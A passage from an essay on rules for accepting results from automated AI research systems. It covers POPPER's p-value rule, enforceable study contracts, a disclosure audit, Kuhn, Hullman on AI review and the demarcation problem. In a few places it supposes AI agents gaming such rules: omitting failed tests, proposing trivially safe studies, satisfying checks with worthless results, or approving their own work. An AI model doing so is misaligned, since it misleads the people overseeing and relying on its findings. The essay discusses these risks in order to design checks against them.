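| 1 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 12.5 |

At the 10% level the product has to reach 10, so the hypothesis passes after the third test. At the 5% level it has to reach 20, so the system must continue. A fourth p-value below about 0.098 would be enough to pass at that level, while a p-value of 1 would halve the product to 6.25. People who disagree about the hypothesis can agree on all of this, as a codified rule requires. The drawback is that the rule is conservative, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to pass at the 10% level.

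In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which set the product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, above the threshold of 10. That final figure is correct only if the system treated the third test as a failure and halved the product.

### What the formula leaves to judgement

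The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. Each p-value must be valid given all the information the agents had when they chose the test. The decision to stop may depend only on evidence the system has already collected.

The formula cannot establish that a test bears on the hypothesis. Suppose an agent tests whether ZAP70 is more active in some tissues than in others. Many genes are, including genes that have nothing to do with interleukin-2. The test might give a p-value small enough to push the product past any threshold, but the conclusion would not follow even though every calculation was correct.

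To measure how much this matters, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets to destroy any relationship, then counted how often each version of the system still accepted a hypothesis. The limit for these false acceptances was 10%. Of the three collections of hypotheses, one came from published research in six fields and the other two concerned genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

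| Version | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| No check of relevance | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Language model estimates the strength of evidence | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |
| Older formula for combining p-values (Fisher's) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The figures partly support stated rules, because a language model that judged the strength of the evidence for itself was too strict on one collection and too lenient on the other two. They also show how much the rule depends on judgement. Without the relevance check, the same formula accepted more than three times as many false gene hypotheses as its limit allowed. The results also depended on the model. The table's figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the full system accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

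The model that checks relevance is itself a learned function, so the argument from computation applies to it too. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters gave 77% that rating. Newer models may do better. In the same study, the reasoning model o1 had false positive rates of 9.1% and 3.1% on the two collections where the team tried it. But someone still has to decide whose relevance ratings to accept.

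The second assumption is also hard to guarantee. A language model's training data may include papers that analyse the same public gene databases, so the model may be able to predict which tests will succeed before it proposes them. The experiment with shuffled data would not reveal this, because shuffling removes the patterns that the model could have learned from those papers.

### Fixing the study before the run

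POPPER's formula works only if the system counts every test. Leaving out the first ZAP70 test would have doubled the final product, and a reader of the finished paper might never have noticed. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) propose "study contracts" to prevent such omissions. A study contract resembles a preregistration that software can enforce. Before the agent starts work, the contract specifies the question, the broadest claim the study may make, the data, the conditions to compare, the metrics and decision rules, the expected runs, the evidence each claim needs, and who has approved the plan.

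The software would enforce it in four ways:

- It takes a digital fingerprint of the approved plan, so that any later change to the plan cancels the approval.
- It counts results against the planned total. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for all 24, and repeated attempts do not increase the total.
- It limits each claim to the evidence. A study without data from a second hospital may report a benchmark result but may not claim that the method works across hospitals.
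- It requires an authenticated person to approve the plan and to release the claims. The agent may draft both but cannot approve either.

Waks and Glocker also offer a stronger argument than the one from computation. If a finished study is missing a file, its claim is inadmissible if the contract required that file, but may stand if the file was optional. A reviewer who sees only the finished study has the same material in both cases and cannot tell them apart, even after training on more past decisions. Somebody has to state the requirement and give it to the reviewer.

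They illustrated the point with eight pairs of small study packages, planting a fault in one package of each pair. A simple program that compared each package with its contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models reviewed the same packages without the contracts. They flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases, declined to decide on 32, failed to give a usable answer on eight, and declared none sound. Between 16 and 18 models detected each fault that made a package contradict itself, such as different budgets for two methods being compared. Only two detected a missing description of how the data were split, and only one detected a missing results file.

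In this demonstration, Waks and Glocker wrote all the cases and gave the program both the contract and a rule for the specific fault. The language models had neither, and were told to abstain when they lacked information. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the comparison cannot show whether a program checks better than a language model that has read the contract.

A fixed plan could also prevent a system from learning as it goes, which is much of the reason for building one. Waks and Glocker answer that the contract should specify which changes the agent may make and under what conditions, but leave the course of the study open. To go beyond these changes, the agent must request new approval or label the work exploratory. So far they have put only a small part of this into practice, mainly the rules for retries. They stress that an agent could follow a contract perfectly and still reach a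 false conclusion. An agent could also improve its record by proposing studies so trivial that they cannot fail.

### A checklist for what systems disclose

Outsiders can apply rules of this kind only if builders release the necessary records. Ding and colleagues examined what the builders of 24 research systems had made public. Most had released their code (83%) and their prompts (71%), the written instructions to the language model. Far fewer had released the random seeds or execution logs that would let somebody retrace a run. For eight of the systems, the builders did not disclose how they had selected the results they reported.

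The survey turns these findings into a checklist for reviewers. Five items come from the audit, and three are proposals that the audit did not measure.

| What a paper should disclose | Problem it addresses | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | Hidden human labour | 88% |
| Code | Runs nobody can reproduce | 83% |
| Number of attempts and how results were selected | Reporting only the successes | 67% |
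| Random seeds or execution logs | Runs nobody can reproduce | 38% |
| How the system checked novelty | Exaggerated claims of novelty | 38% |
| Source and tuning of the methods used for comparison | Weak competitors | Not measured |
| Whether the reviewer is independent of the system | Systems that approve their own work | Not measured |
| Hypotheses recorded in advance | Biased choice of problems | Not measured |

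Each item has a minimum standard. A link to a code repository is not enough without the software environment, scripts and data needed for a rerun. A novelty check must list the literature searched and include an independently verified sample.

The audit also gives a reason to ask for independent reviewers. In nine of the 24 systems, the results of one round influenced the next. Seven of the nine relied on an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer, and the builders of another released no evidence of how its feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that does not use a language model, used a physical measurement to choose its next experiment.

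The percentages are approximate. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, and one person did the main classification. When a second person classified ten of the systems using the same written definitions, the two agreed on 90% of the judgements about released materials but only 60% of those about novelty checks and the selection of results. The second person had read only the abstracts, which may account for much of the disagreement. If it does not, the definitions for those two items are too vague to use in a codified rule, since two people applied them to the same system and disagreed on whether it passed.

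## The view that no list of rules can replace expert judgement

Two people who classified systems for Ding and colleagues disagreed, and better definitions might have helped them. Supporters of expert judgement doubt that wording alone would ever remove such disagreements. They think a written criterion can guide people who know a field, but somebody still has to decide what it means in a particular case and how much weight to give it against other criteria.

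### Kuhn's five criteria

The best-known argument for this comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). Fifteen years earlier he had written that no proof can settle the choice between two fundamental theories, and had asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group. Critics accused him of turning science into "mob psychology". He replied that scientists do share standards, and listed five characteristics of a good theory:

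- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related subjects.
- Scope: it explains more than the observations it was designed for.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena or new relationships.

Kuhn agreed with traditional philosophers that these criteria are vital, but he thought that each is imprecise and that they often conflict. His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy.

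| Criterion | Which theory it favoured | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Neither | Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, over 60 years after Copernicus's death |
| Consistency with other theories | Ptolemy | The physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps |
| Simplicity of calculation | Neither | Predicting a planet's position took about the same work |
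| Simplicity of explanation | Copernicus | He needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of the motions |

A rule requiring better predictions and agreement with accepted physics would have rejected Copernicus's system. The only criterion in its favour was simplicity, in a sense that most astronomers had no special reason to prefer because their job was to calculate positions. Kepler and Galileo did care about this kind of simplicity. Kuhn writes that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to choose the new system, nobody would have made it more accurate, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

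Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favor each of two rival theories in different respects. In the eighteenth century, the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. But the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

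Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. He saw this as an advantage, because nobody can know early on which theory will succeed, and a community whose members weigh the criteria differently can divide its effort among several. A thousand copies of one pipeline, all weighing the criteria the same way, would all pursue the same theory.

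### Whether a formula could make the choice

Scientists who disagree about a theory may still be using the same formula, as Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, pointed out in reply to Kuhn. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory T after new evidence E:

P(T | E) = P(T)·P(E | T) / [P(T)·P(E | T) + P(not T)·P(E | not T)].

Suppose an experiment gives a result that has a 90% probability if a theory is true and a 10% probability if it is false. A scientist who previously gave the theory a 50% chance should now give it 90%. A colleague who gave it only 5% should now give it 32%. Both have calculated correctly. A second independent result of the same strength would bring them to about 99% and 81%. Evidence will bring them together like this only if they agree on how probable each result is if the theory is true and if it is false.

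Scientists therefore use judgement to choose the numbers they put into the formula. For Salmon, the starting probability represents arguments about plausibility. For example, physicists expected gravity to weaken with the square of the distance because the surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. Salmon found it frightening that a purely personal probability could be low because the scientist had a hangover or disliked the politics of the theory's author. He preferred to ask how often similar hypotheses had succeeded, but admitted that this would be very hard to work out. A machine that has tested thousands of predictions about gene function could use their success rate as the starting probability for the next one, but it would have no comparable record for a new fundamental theory.

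Combining several criteria raises another problem if they provide only rankings. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote cannot produce a winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to this situation. With three or more theories, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

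- It gives a complete ranking whatever the criteria's rankings are.
- It prefers A to B whenever every criterion does.
- Its comparison of A and B does not depend on how the criteria rank C.
- It does not let one criterion decide every comparison.

A method can avoid the theorem's conclusion if it also uses how much better one theory is than another, and if somebody decides how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. Statisticians do this when they choose between models. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria both score a model's fit and subtract a penalty for each parameter. The Akaike penalty is 2, while the Bayesian one is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 6.9 for 1,000 observations. With that many observations, an extra parameter that improves the fit by 4 on the same scale is worth adding under the Akaike criterion but not under the Bayesian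 one. A program can apply either rule, but a person has to choose the rule, usually by asking whether the model is meant to predict or to find the true structure.

The philosopher John Norton thinks that "values" is the wrong word for Kuhn's criteria. In his course notes for *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*, he compares Kuhn's account to a description of a cult, whose members may also share vague and conflicting standards and argue about them at length. Norton argues that science is different because its best criteria lead towards the truth. An inconsistent theory cannot be true, and accurate predictions are a sign that a theory is true. He finds simplicity the hardest criterion to defend in this way. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, he adds that two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, which is impossible if they disagree about a fact.

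This objection gives builders a good reason to include consistency and accuracy among a system's criteria, but it does not tell them how to weigh the two. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Howard Sankey regards scientific norms as reliable means of reaching the truth, but thinks scientists have to judge which norms are relevant and how much each matters.

### Skills that nobody can write down

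Polanyi thought physicists were right to ignore Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments even though they could not find the mistake. He attributed such judgements to what he called tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully express. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards that side, in a curve that depends on the angle of the tilt and the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not teach someone to ride. Similarly, a medical student looking at chest X-rays for the first time sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches. After a few weeks of listening to radiologists discuss X-rays, the student begins to see signs of disease. Polanyi thought the rules of scientific method were like the maxims of an art, which help only people who already have the skill to apply them.

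Programs can now learn to interpret X-rays from labelled examples, so this kind of knowledge is not unique to humans. But nobody can read the criterion such a program learns, and advocates of stated rules object to that.

A better reply is that people can often check the result of a skill they can't describe. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a tumour. A hospital could therefore write a clear rule for accepting diagnoses, based on biopsies, without knowing how radiologists recognise tumours. This works where an independent test is available within a reasonable time. Nobody has such a test for whether a research question is worth asking, and a test of whether a new theory is fruitful may take decades.

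### Feyerabend and the value of rules with exceptions

Paul Feyerabend argued more radically in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have broken every methodological rule at some time, and that science could not have progressed otherwise. His main example was Galileo's defence of the moving earth. Opponents pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the earth turned, they argued, the tower would travel a long way east during the fall and leave the stone behind. Galileo answered that the stone shares the tower's motion, but he did not yet have a well-tested theory of motion to support this. Under a rule against theories that conflict with established observations, he would have had to give up. Feyerabend wrote that the only principle that never obstructs progress is "anything goes". He later explained that this was what a horrified rationalist would conclude from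 a close look at history, not a rule he was recommending.

A rule can have exceptions and still improve decisions on average. Suppose 1,000 proposed theories conflict with well-established observations, and ten of them are right. A rule that rejects all 1,000 is right 99% of the time. A historian who studies only great discoveries will find the ten but not the other 990, and may conclude that breaking the rule leads to progress. Feyerabend's case histories show that the rule has exceptions, but they don't show how often it is right, which we need to know to judge it.

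A rule that is right 99% of the time may still not be good enough, because its mistakes could do great harm. In this example, the rule is worth having only if the benefit of a right theory is less than 99 times the loss from pursuing a wrong one. If one of the ten right theories it rejects is the theory that the earth moves, ignoring the rule would probably have been better.

The historical examples are stronger evidence against rigid rules about what to investigate than against rigid rules about what to publish. Galileo needed the freedom to work on his idea, which did not require other astronomers to accept it immediately. An automated system can likewise apply a looser filter to the ideas it investigates than to the results it publishes.

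### Hullman on signs of quality in AI review

Reviewers with too many papers to read are increasingly tempted to let software make such judgements. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research used to receive 500 submissions every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman's (2026) blog post about her paper on quality filters.

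Hullman collected 40 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science and kept the 23 that explicitly connect something software can detect with the quality of research. The proposed signs of quality include complete reporting of settings, conclusions that trace back to specific evidence, statistical significance, and coverage of related literature. Many of the 23 papers cite the movement to reform science as if it had already established what these signs mean. Because she selected papers that make this connection, her survey shows how they argue for it but not how common the argument is. She then examines three of the signs in detail.

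Researchers who analyse the same data can reach different conclusions, as happened when many teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some papers therefore propose a "multiverse analysis", in which software runs every reasonable version of the analysis and readers treat agreement between the results as a sign of credibility.

Hullman objects that the versions are not a random sample from any population, so the share that agree is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 80 of 100 analyses find an effect. If those 80 leave out a variable that distorts the result, the other 20 are right. Adding more versions of the faulty analysis would also raise the share. Experts have to decide which versions belong in the set, and they often disagree. Cheap computing makes this harder. Economics papers typically report about 50 versions of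 an analysis, but under one model she cites, researchers with AI would need about 7,000 to keep the same rate of false discoveries. Reviewers would then have to interpret far more results without a better theory for doing so.

There is no obvious definition of a successful replication. Suppose a first study finds an improvement of 6 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level, and a second finds 3 points with the same standard error, which is not. The two estimates are quite compatible, since they differ by only 3 points and the standard error of that difference is about 3.5. Yet by a common definition the replication has failed, because the second result is not significant.

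A real improvement may also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably, or because the original paper claimed too much. Hullman gives the example of a method that supposedly helps a model with unfamiliar data in general, but helps only with one kind of prompt. The general claim fails, although the narrower improvement is real. A model that has seen the test questions during training, by contrast, can beat its competitors every time even if it is no better. Researchers also cannot observe a study's true replication rate directly. If repetitions differ slightly, for example in the computers they use, some uncertainty about the average rate remains no matter how many are run.

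A preregistered, dated plan helps readers distinguish predictions from explanations that came later. Hullman argues against a ban on using the same data to choose an analysis and to report its result, because the conclusion is valid if the error calculation accounts for everything the researchers did. In the overnight run, a threshold strict enough for 1,000 tests would meet this condition without a registered plan, although readers would need a complete log to confirm the number of tests.

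She also worries that compulsory preregistration would penalise exploratory work. Much of machine learning has advanced through repeated changes to benchmarks and the study of errors, which researchers can rarely plan in advance. Registering a plan also does not guarantee that reviewers will check it. In a sample of 201 articles from PLOS journals, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the plan.

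Hullman expects authors to change their work to suit whatever the software rewards. If robust and preregistered results get a paper accepted, authors will have less reason to spend time on better theory, which software cannot easily detect. She therefore disagrees with researchers who want to suspend AI review until it is impossible to game. She thinks it will always be possible to game, because no small and stable set of signs captures scientific quality.

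### Stating what a signal is for

Hullman still wants to use AI in review. She proposes that the designers of each tool state which signal it detects, what the signal is supposed to reveal, and which decision it should influence. They should also describe how the signal could mislead reviewers and how authors might respond to it. She illustrates this with the robustness of a paper that introduces a new technique:

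| What the designers state | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality of interest | Whether the technique really is better than earlier ones |
| Signal | Share of analyses in which the result stays significant and in the same direction |
| Decision | Send papers with a low share to experts, who may reject them |
| Assumptions | Every analysis is reasonable, addresses the same question, and is more likely to succeed if the claim is credible |
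| Possible failures | Only one analysis can be right, or all of them share a faulty measurement or benchmark |
| Likely misreading | Reviewers take the share for the probability that the claim is true |
| Likely response by authors | They avoid techniques that work well only under some conditions |

Early research on language models might have failed this filter, she notes, because its successes were so uneven.

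A more demanding version of the proposal requires a calculation. The designers specify how the signal relates to the quality of interest and how good or bad each decision would be. The value of a signal S is then

E[max over a of E(u(a) | S)] − max over a of E(u(a)),

where a is a possible decision and u(a) is how good it turns out to be. This is the expected result of deciding as well as possible with the signal, minus the expected result of deciding as well as possible without it.

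Hullman's comparison of significance and replication in psychology, mentioned earlier, is a calculation of this kind. In it, a reviewer decides whether to flag a study as fragile. In one version, a study counts as fragile if its true effect is too small relative to the noise to give 80% power. In the other, it counts as fragile if it has the direction of the effect wrong. The table shows how often the best possible decision would be right.

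| What the reviewer knows | Is the effect large enough relative to the noise? | Is the direction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general pattern in the field | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether an exact replication succeeded | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

The figures in the last column are identical because neither significance nor replication ever changes the decision, though both can still be informative about direction. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the reviewer flags a study only if its direction is more likely wrong than right, and none of the signals raises the chance of a wrong direction above half.

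Statistical significance could become a useful signal if someone weighed missed errors and false alarms differently. Suppose that 97% of significant results and 72% of non-significant ones have the right direction, and that missing a wrong direction is three times as bad as flagging a correct study. The reviewer should then flag any study with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, which means flagging the non-significant ones.

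The first column also supports the earlier reply to Feyerabend. Replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to be true, yet in this model it improves decisions about noise on average. Hullman's objections therefore count against making these signs universal requirements, but they don't rule out using them in particular decisions.

Some designers want to avoid the problem by letting human reviewers decide what to do with the software's warnings. She replies that if the designers cannot explain how to use a warning, the average reviewer is unlikely to know either. Experiments on AI-assisted decisions show that people rely too much on the software's output, especially when they lack time or expertise to check it.

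She doubts that any checklist can identify good science, but her proposal would make designers write down more than they do now. They would state the assumptions behind one tool and one decision so that others could dispute them, without having to set a universal standard.

### An argument about formal standards

Two participants in a 2011 discussion on LessWrong disagreed about whether formal standards keep researchers honest. One wanted strict rules for hypotheses, such as testability, logical consistency and mathematical proof, but did not count peer review because it seemed to involve too much subjective judgement. This participant admitted that a trivial theory or an unimportant theorem could satisfy the rules, but thought the rules would at least let people assess quality objectively.

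The advocate of rules also argued that strict standards make a bad field easier to recognise. A formal system that regularly produced false statements would probably produce some obviously false ones, and outsiders would notice. When methods are vague, people can bend them to avoid embarrassing mistakes while still making complicated false claims.

The critic replied with an example from computer science. Some of its subfields have reached a dead end because every obvious improvement requires solving a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Researchers still have to publish, so they invent another complicated approximate method, describe it in pages of correct mathematics, test it carefully on standard benchmarks and report an improvement of a few percentage points. The papers meet every formal requirement, but the critic considered nearly all of them worthless because the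 methods would be extremely difficult to use in practice and the gain is tiny. The critic argued that no formal standard, except perhaps in pure mathematics, works well if many very clever people have an incentive to get around it.

The advocate asked whether such fields would do better without the standards. Mathematicians publish obscure results too, but giving up proofs would not improve their subject. Researchers should be free to publish conjectures and analogies, as long as an agreed method can eventually show whether they are true.

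The critic accepted this for mathematics, where a result needs only a valid proof. Claims about the real world must also describe it accurately, and nobody has found a procedure for checking this. More rigour is not always better, because it takes time from other work. Physicists often assume that their functions are well behaved in ways that mathematicians would not allow, and they are right to do so. The critic concluded that science always needs a final check by common sense.

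The advocate agreed that common sense decides whether a field's rules are sensible, and added that people appeal to "common sense" when they don't know how they reached a decision. But judging the rules of a whole field is easier than judging each of its theories, so objective rules are useful. Neither participant thought much disagreement remained.

Both assumed that people can tell when a field has gone wrong. *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream* (2011), a post on the same forum, suggests two warning signs for outsiders. The first is a shortage of problems that are both interesting and solvable, which can lead researchers to invent clever-looking nonsense. The second is that ideologues or powerful interest groups care about the answer. These are rules of thumb from one person's reading, with no systematic evidence behind them.

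The post also mentions a case where expert judgement did poorly. The Bogdanoff brothers received doctorates and published in reputable peer-reviewed physics journals. When doubts arose, several qualified physicists could not clearly tell whether the work was sound. A commenter objected that intense public scrutiny later exposed the brothers as frauds. The author replied that equally bad work probably survives where the public takes no interest.

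The advocate's last point matters most for automated systems. Nobody can carefully judge 1,000 hypotheses a night, but a group of experts could spend a month examining the rule that every hypothesis must pass. This would save less effort if the system learned to satisfy the rule with worthless results, as the critic believed computer scientists had done. The rule itself would not have changed, so the experts could discover the problem only by judging individual results.

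## Can a criterion of acceptable science be stated?

A rule for accepting results must first define what makes a result acceptable. Karl Popper made the best-known attempt in the 1930s, when he proposed falsifiability as the mark of empirical science. Philosophers call the task of distinguishing science from non-science the demarcation problem. They still disagree about whether Popper's criterion is right, and some doubt that anyone can find one that is.

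### Popper's criterion

Popper's proposal has a logical part and a methodological part. For the logical part, he wrote that scientific statements "must be capable of conflicting with possible, or conceivable observations". Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) that Popper relied on "basic statements", which describe single observable events, such as "this yeast strain, which lacks gene G, grew at the normal rate on nutrient N". A claim is falsifiable if it logically contradicts at least one basic statement. "Every strain that lacks gene G grows slowly on nutrient N" contradicts the statement about the yeast strain, so it is falsifiable. The event described in the basic statement need not happen, and nobody needs the equipment to observe it. Only logical form counts, so a claim can be falsifiable without any evidence in its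 favour.

The methodological part concerns what people do after a test fails. They can nearly always save a claim by adding an excuse, so Popper required scientists to accept a falsification when it occurs. He thought Marxism had once been scientific, because it made testable predictions, but that it lost this status when its followers refused to accept that some had failed. According to Pigliucci's summary in *The Demarcation Problem*, Popper did allow "ad hoc" changes, but each one lowers the theory's scientific status. An ad hoc change serves only to escape a failed test and has no new testable consequences.

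A program could apply the logical part of Popper's criterion to a single sentence, but to apply the methodological part it would also need a history of the sentence and its defenders. Astrology shows why both parts are necessary. Its predictions were falsifiable, since researchers have tested and refuted them. Popper can therefore call astrology unscientific only because astrologers did not give it up.

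Popper himself once misapplied the logical part. He argued that the theory of natural selection came close to the statement "survivors survive", which no observation could contradict. Biologists pointed out that many of the theory's predictions had later passed field and laboratory tests. In 1977 Popper withdrew the claim and called the theory testable, though difficult to test. The criterion is exact for sentences in formal logic, but translating a theory into such sentences takes knowledge of the subject.

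### Turning the criterion into a program

Suppose a builder writes hypotheses in formal logic, as the builders of the robot Adam did. The logical part then becomes a short procedure:

1. Check that the hypothesis does not contradict itself. A self-contradictory claim conflicts with every observation and would otherwise always pass.
2. Go through the possible basic statements and try to prove that the hypothesis contradicts one of them.
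3. Pass the hypothesis as soon as a proof turns up.

No program can reliably check whether hypotheses contradict each other if they can use all of standard logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether one statement follows from another. A program will eventually find a contradiction if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. A builder can avoid this problem by restricting the language used to state hypotheses, for example to a fixed list of genes, nutrients and growth rates.

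The program would also pass the hypothesis "strains that lack gene G grow slowly on nutrient N, and an undetectable spirit wants them to", because the same observations would contradict it with or without the spirit. The program could test each half separately, but only if somebody had divided the hypothesis in the right place.

Claims that something exists are a harder case for Popper's criterion. "Some material conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature" is reasonable to investigate, but a million failed attempts would not contradict it, because the next material might succeed. Larry Laudan (1983) complained in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that the criterion leaves even the status of "there are atoms" unclear. Limiting the search often helps. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so "one of yeast's genes encodes this enzyme" would be refuted if someone tested them all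 and found none that did. But adding a limit changes the claim, and the system's builder has to choose the limit.

Observations never strictly contradict a claim about probability. If a treatment helps 60% of patients, the chance that it fails in 20 patients in a row is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, so even that result is possible if the claim is true. Popper answered that scientists may decide to treat sufficiently improbable results as forbidden. They then need a threshold, which they cannot derive from logic, and any threshold will reject some true claims. Nearly everything an automated science system reports is statistical, so in practice its builder has to replace Popper's logical test with a rule about error rates, such as the one in the POPPER system.

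The most serious difficulty is that a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. To predict slow growth, a biologist must also assume that the strain lacks gene G, that the nutrient is pure and that no other gene has the same function. The prediction P follows from the theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If P is false, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ must be false, but we can't deduce which one from logic alone.

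The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this problem, which philosophers often call the Duhem-Quine thesis because W. V. Quine later extended it. Pigliucci thinks it is important to distinguish the two versions. Duhem was concerned with adjustments within the theory's own subject, while Quine held that people could respond to a failed prediction by changing any of their beliefs, including the laws of logic. Even under Duhem's narrower version, the program can report that something is wrong after a failed test, but it cannot attribute the failure to the hypothesis without further instructions.

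### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice faced this choice with the same theory. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the large planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune there. In 1859 he reported that Mercury also departed from its predicted motion, and he again proposed an unknown planet, which astronomers called Vulcan.

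| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction | The planet's position in the sky | How fast the orbit's closest point to the sun moves round (it is about 43 arcseconds per century too fast, or roughly a hundredth of a degree) |
| Assumption that Le Verrier changed | No unknown planet beyond Uranus | No unknown planet or group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit |
| New prediction | A planet at a calculated place in the sky | A planet visible during an eclipse, or as a dot crossing the sun |
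| Result | Observers found Neptune within one degree of that place | Several people reported sightings, but nobody confirmed one |
| Accepted explanation | Neptune's gravity | Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) |

A strict rule to reject any theory that fails a test would have ruled out Newton's theory because of Uranus's unexpected orbit, just before one of the theory's greatest successes, the prediction of Neptune. A rule against ad hoc changes would have allowed both Neptune and Vulcan, the planet later proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, since each proposal made a new prediction that astronomers could check. A program could enforce the second rule by requiring the system to name a new test whenever it changes an assumption to save a hypothesis, and to run the test before it reports anything. But the program could not have determined from the two proposals alone which planet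 existed.

Probability can help to judge which assumption is more likely to be at fault when a prediction fails, if someone supplies the starting figures. Suppose an astronomer in 1845 is 95% sure of Newton's theory and 70% sure that the list of planets is complete, treats the two as independent, and makes a prediction that will succeed if both are right and fail otherwise. After the failure, the astronomer should still be 85% sure of the theory (0.95 × 0.3 divided by 1 − 0.95 × 0.7) but only 10% sure of the list, so it is sensible to look for another planet.

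After the discovery of Neptune, the astronomer might be 99% sure of Newton's theory. If the astronomer is still 70% sure that the list of planets is complete, the wrong prediction of Mercury's orbit lowers confidence in the theory only to 97%. The astronomer should again look for a planet, but this time will never find it, even though the reasoning is as good as it was for Neptune. Bayes's theorem shows how to revise the two beliefs together, but it cannot correct an initial confidence that the evidence has made too high.

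### Lakatos on research programmes

The search for Vulcan also raised the question of when to stop. After each failure, a defender of Newton could suggest something else, such as a ring of bodies too small to see. If each suggestion were testable, a rule against ad hoc changes would permit them all.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, therefore wanted to judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists change when a prediction fails. Each change produces a new theory. The programme is progressive if each new theory predicts more than the last and observations confirm some of its surprising predictions. It is degenerating if scientists invent each new theory only to fit facts they already know. The proposal that led to the discovery of Neptune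 was progressive, while by 1900 the attempts to explain Mercury's orbit had produced no confirmed prediction.

By this standard, scientists can judge a rescue only after they have seen its results. In 1860 nobody could have known whether the hypothesis of Vulcan belonged to a progressive series or a degenerating one. Even a long run of failures is not conclusive, because a programme may recover. Feyerabend objected that scientists cannot act on the standard without a time limit, but that any time limit might lead them to abandon a programme just before it recovers. Lakatos accepted that scientists may rationally continue with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record, but he thought that journals and funders might refuse to support them.

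An automated system is in a better position than Le Verrier's successors, who waited 56 years for general relativity. If a yeast experiment takes a few days, the system can learn within weeks whether a changed assumption leads to new successes. It can also log every rescue and every prediction that followed. The builder could set a limit of, say, three failed rescues, after which the hypothesis goes to a person. This limit would be arbitrary, but people could agree on whether the system had reached it. The method offers little help to an editor who has to accept or reject a single new result today.

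### Laudan's argument

Laudan thought that philosophers should stop looking for a better line. His argument has five steps:

1. A satisfactory criterion must agree with the clear cases of science and non-science. It must identify a difference in how well people can justify their beliefs, and it must be precise enough to apply.
2. It must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. With only a necessary condition, one can say that astrology is not science, but not that physics is. With only a sufficient condition, one can say that physics is science, but not that astrology isn't.
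3. Every proposal so far has failed to meet these requirements.
4. The beliefs and activities that people call scientific differ so much in their evidence, methods and rate of progress that they probably share no feature that could serve as a criterion.
5. The search for a criterion assumes that such a feature exists, so the demarcation problem is a false problem.

Most of the paper supports the third step:

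| Proposed mark of science | Laudan's objection |
|---|---|
| Certainty | By the mid-nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory may need correction |
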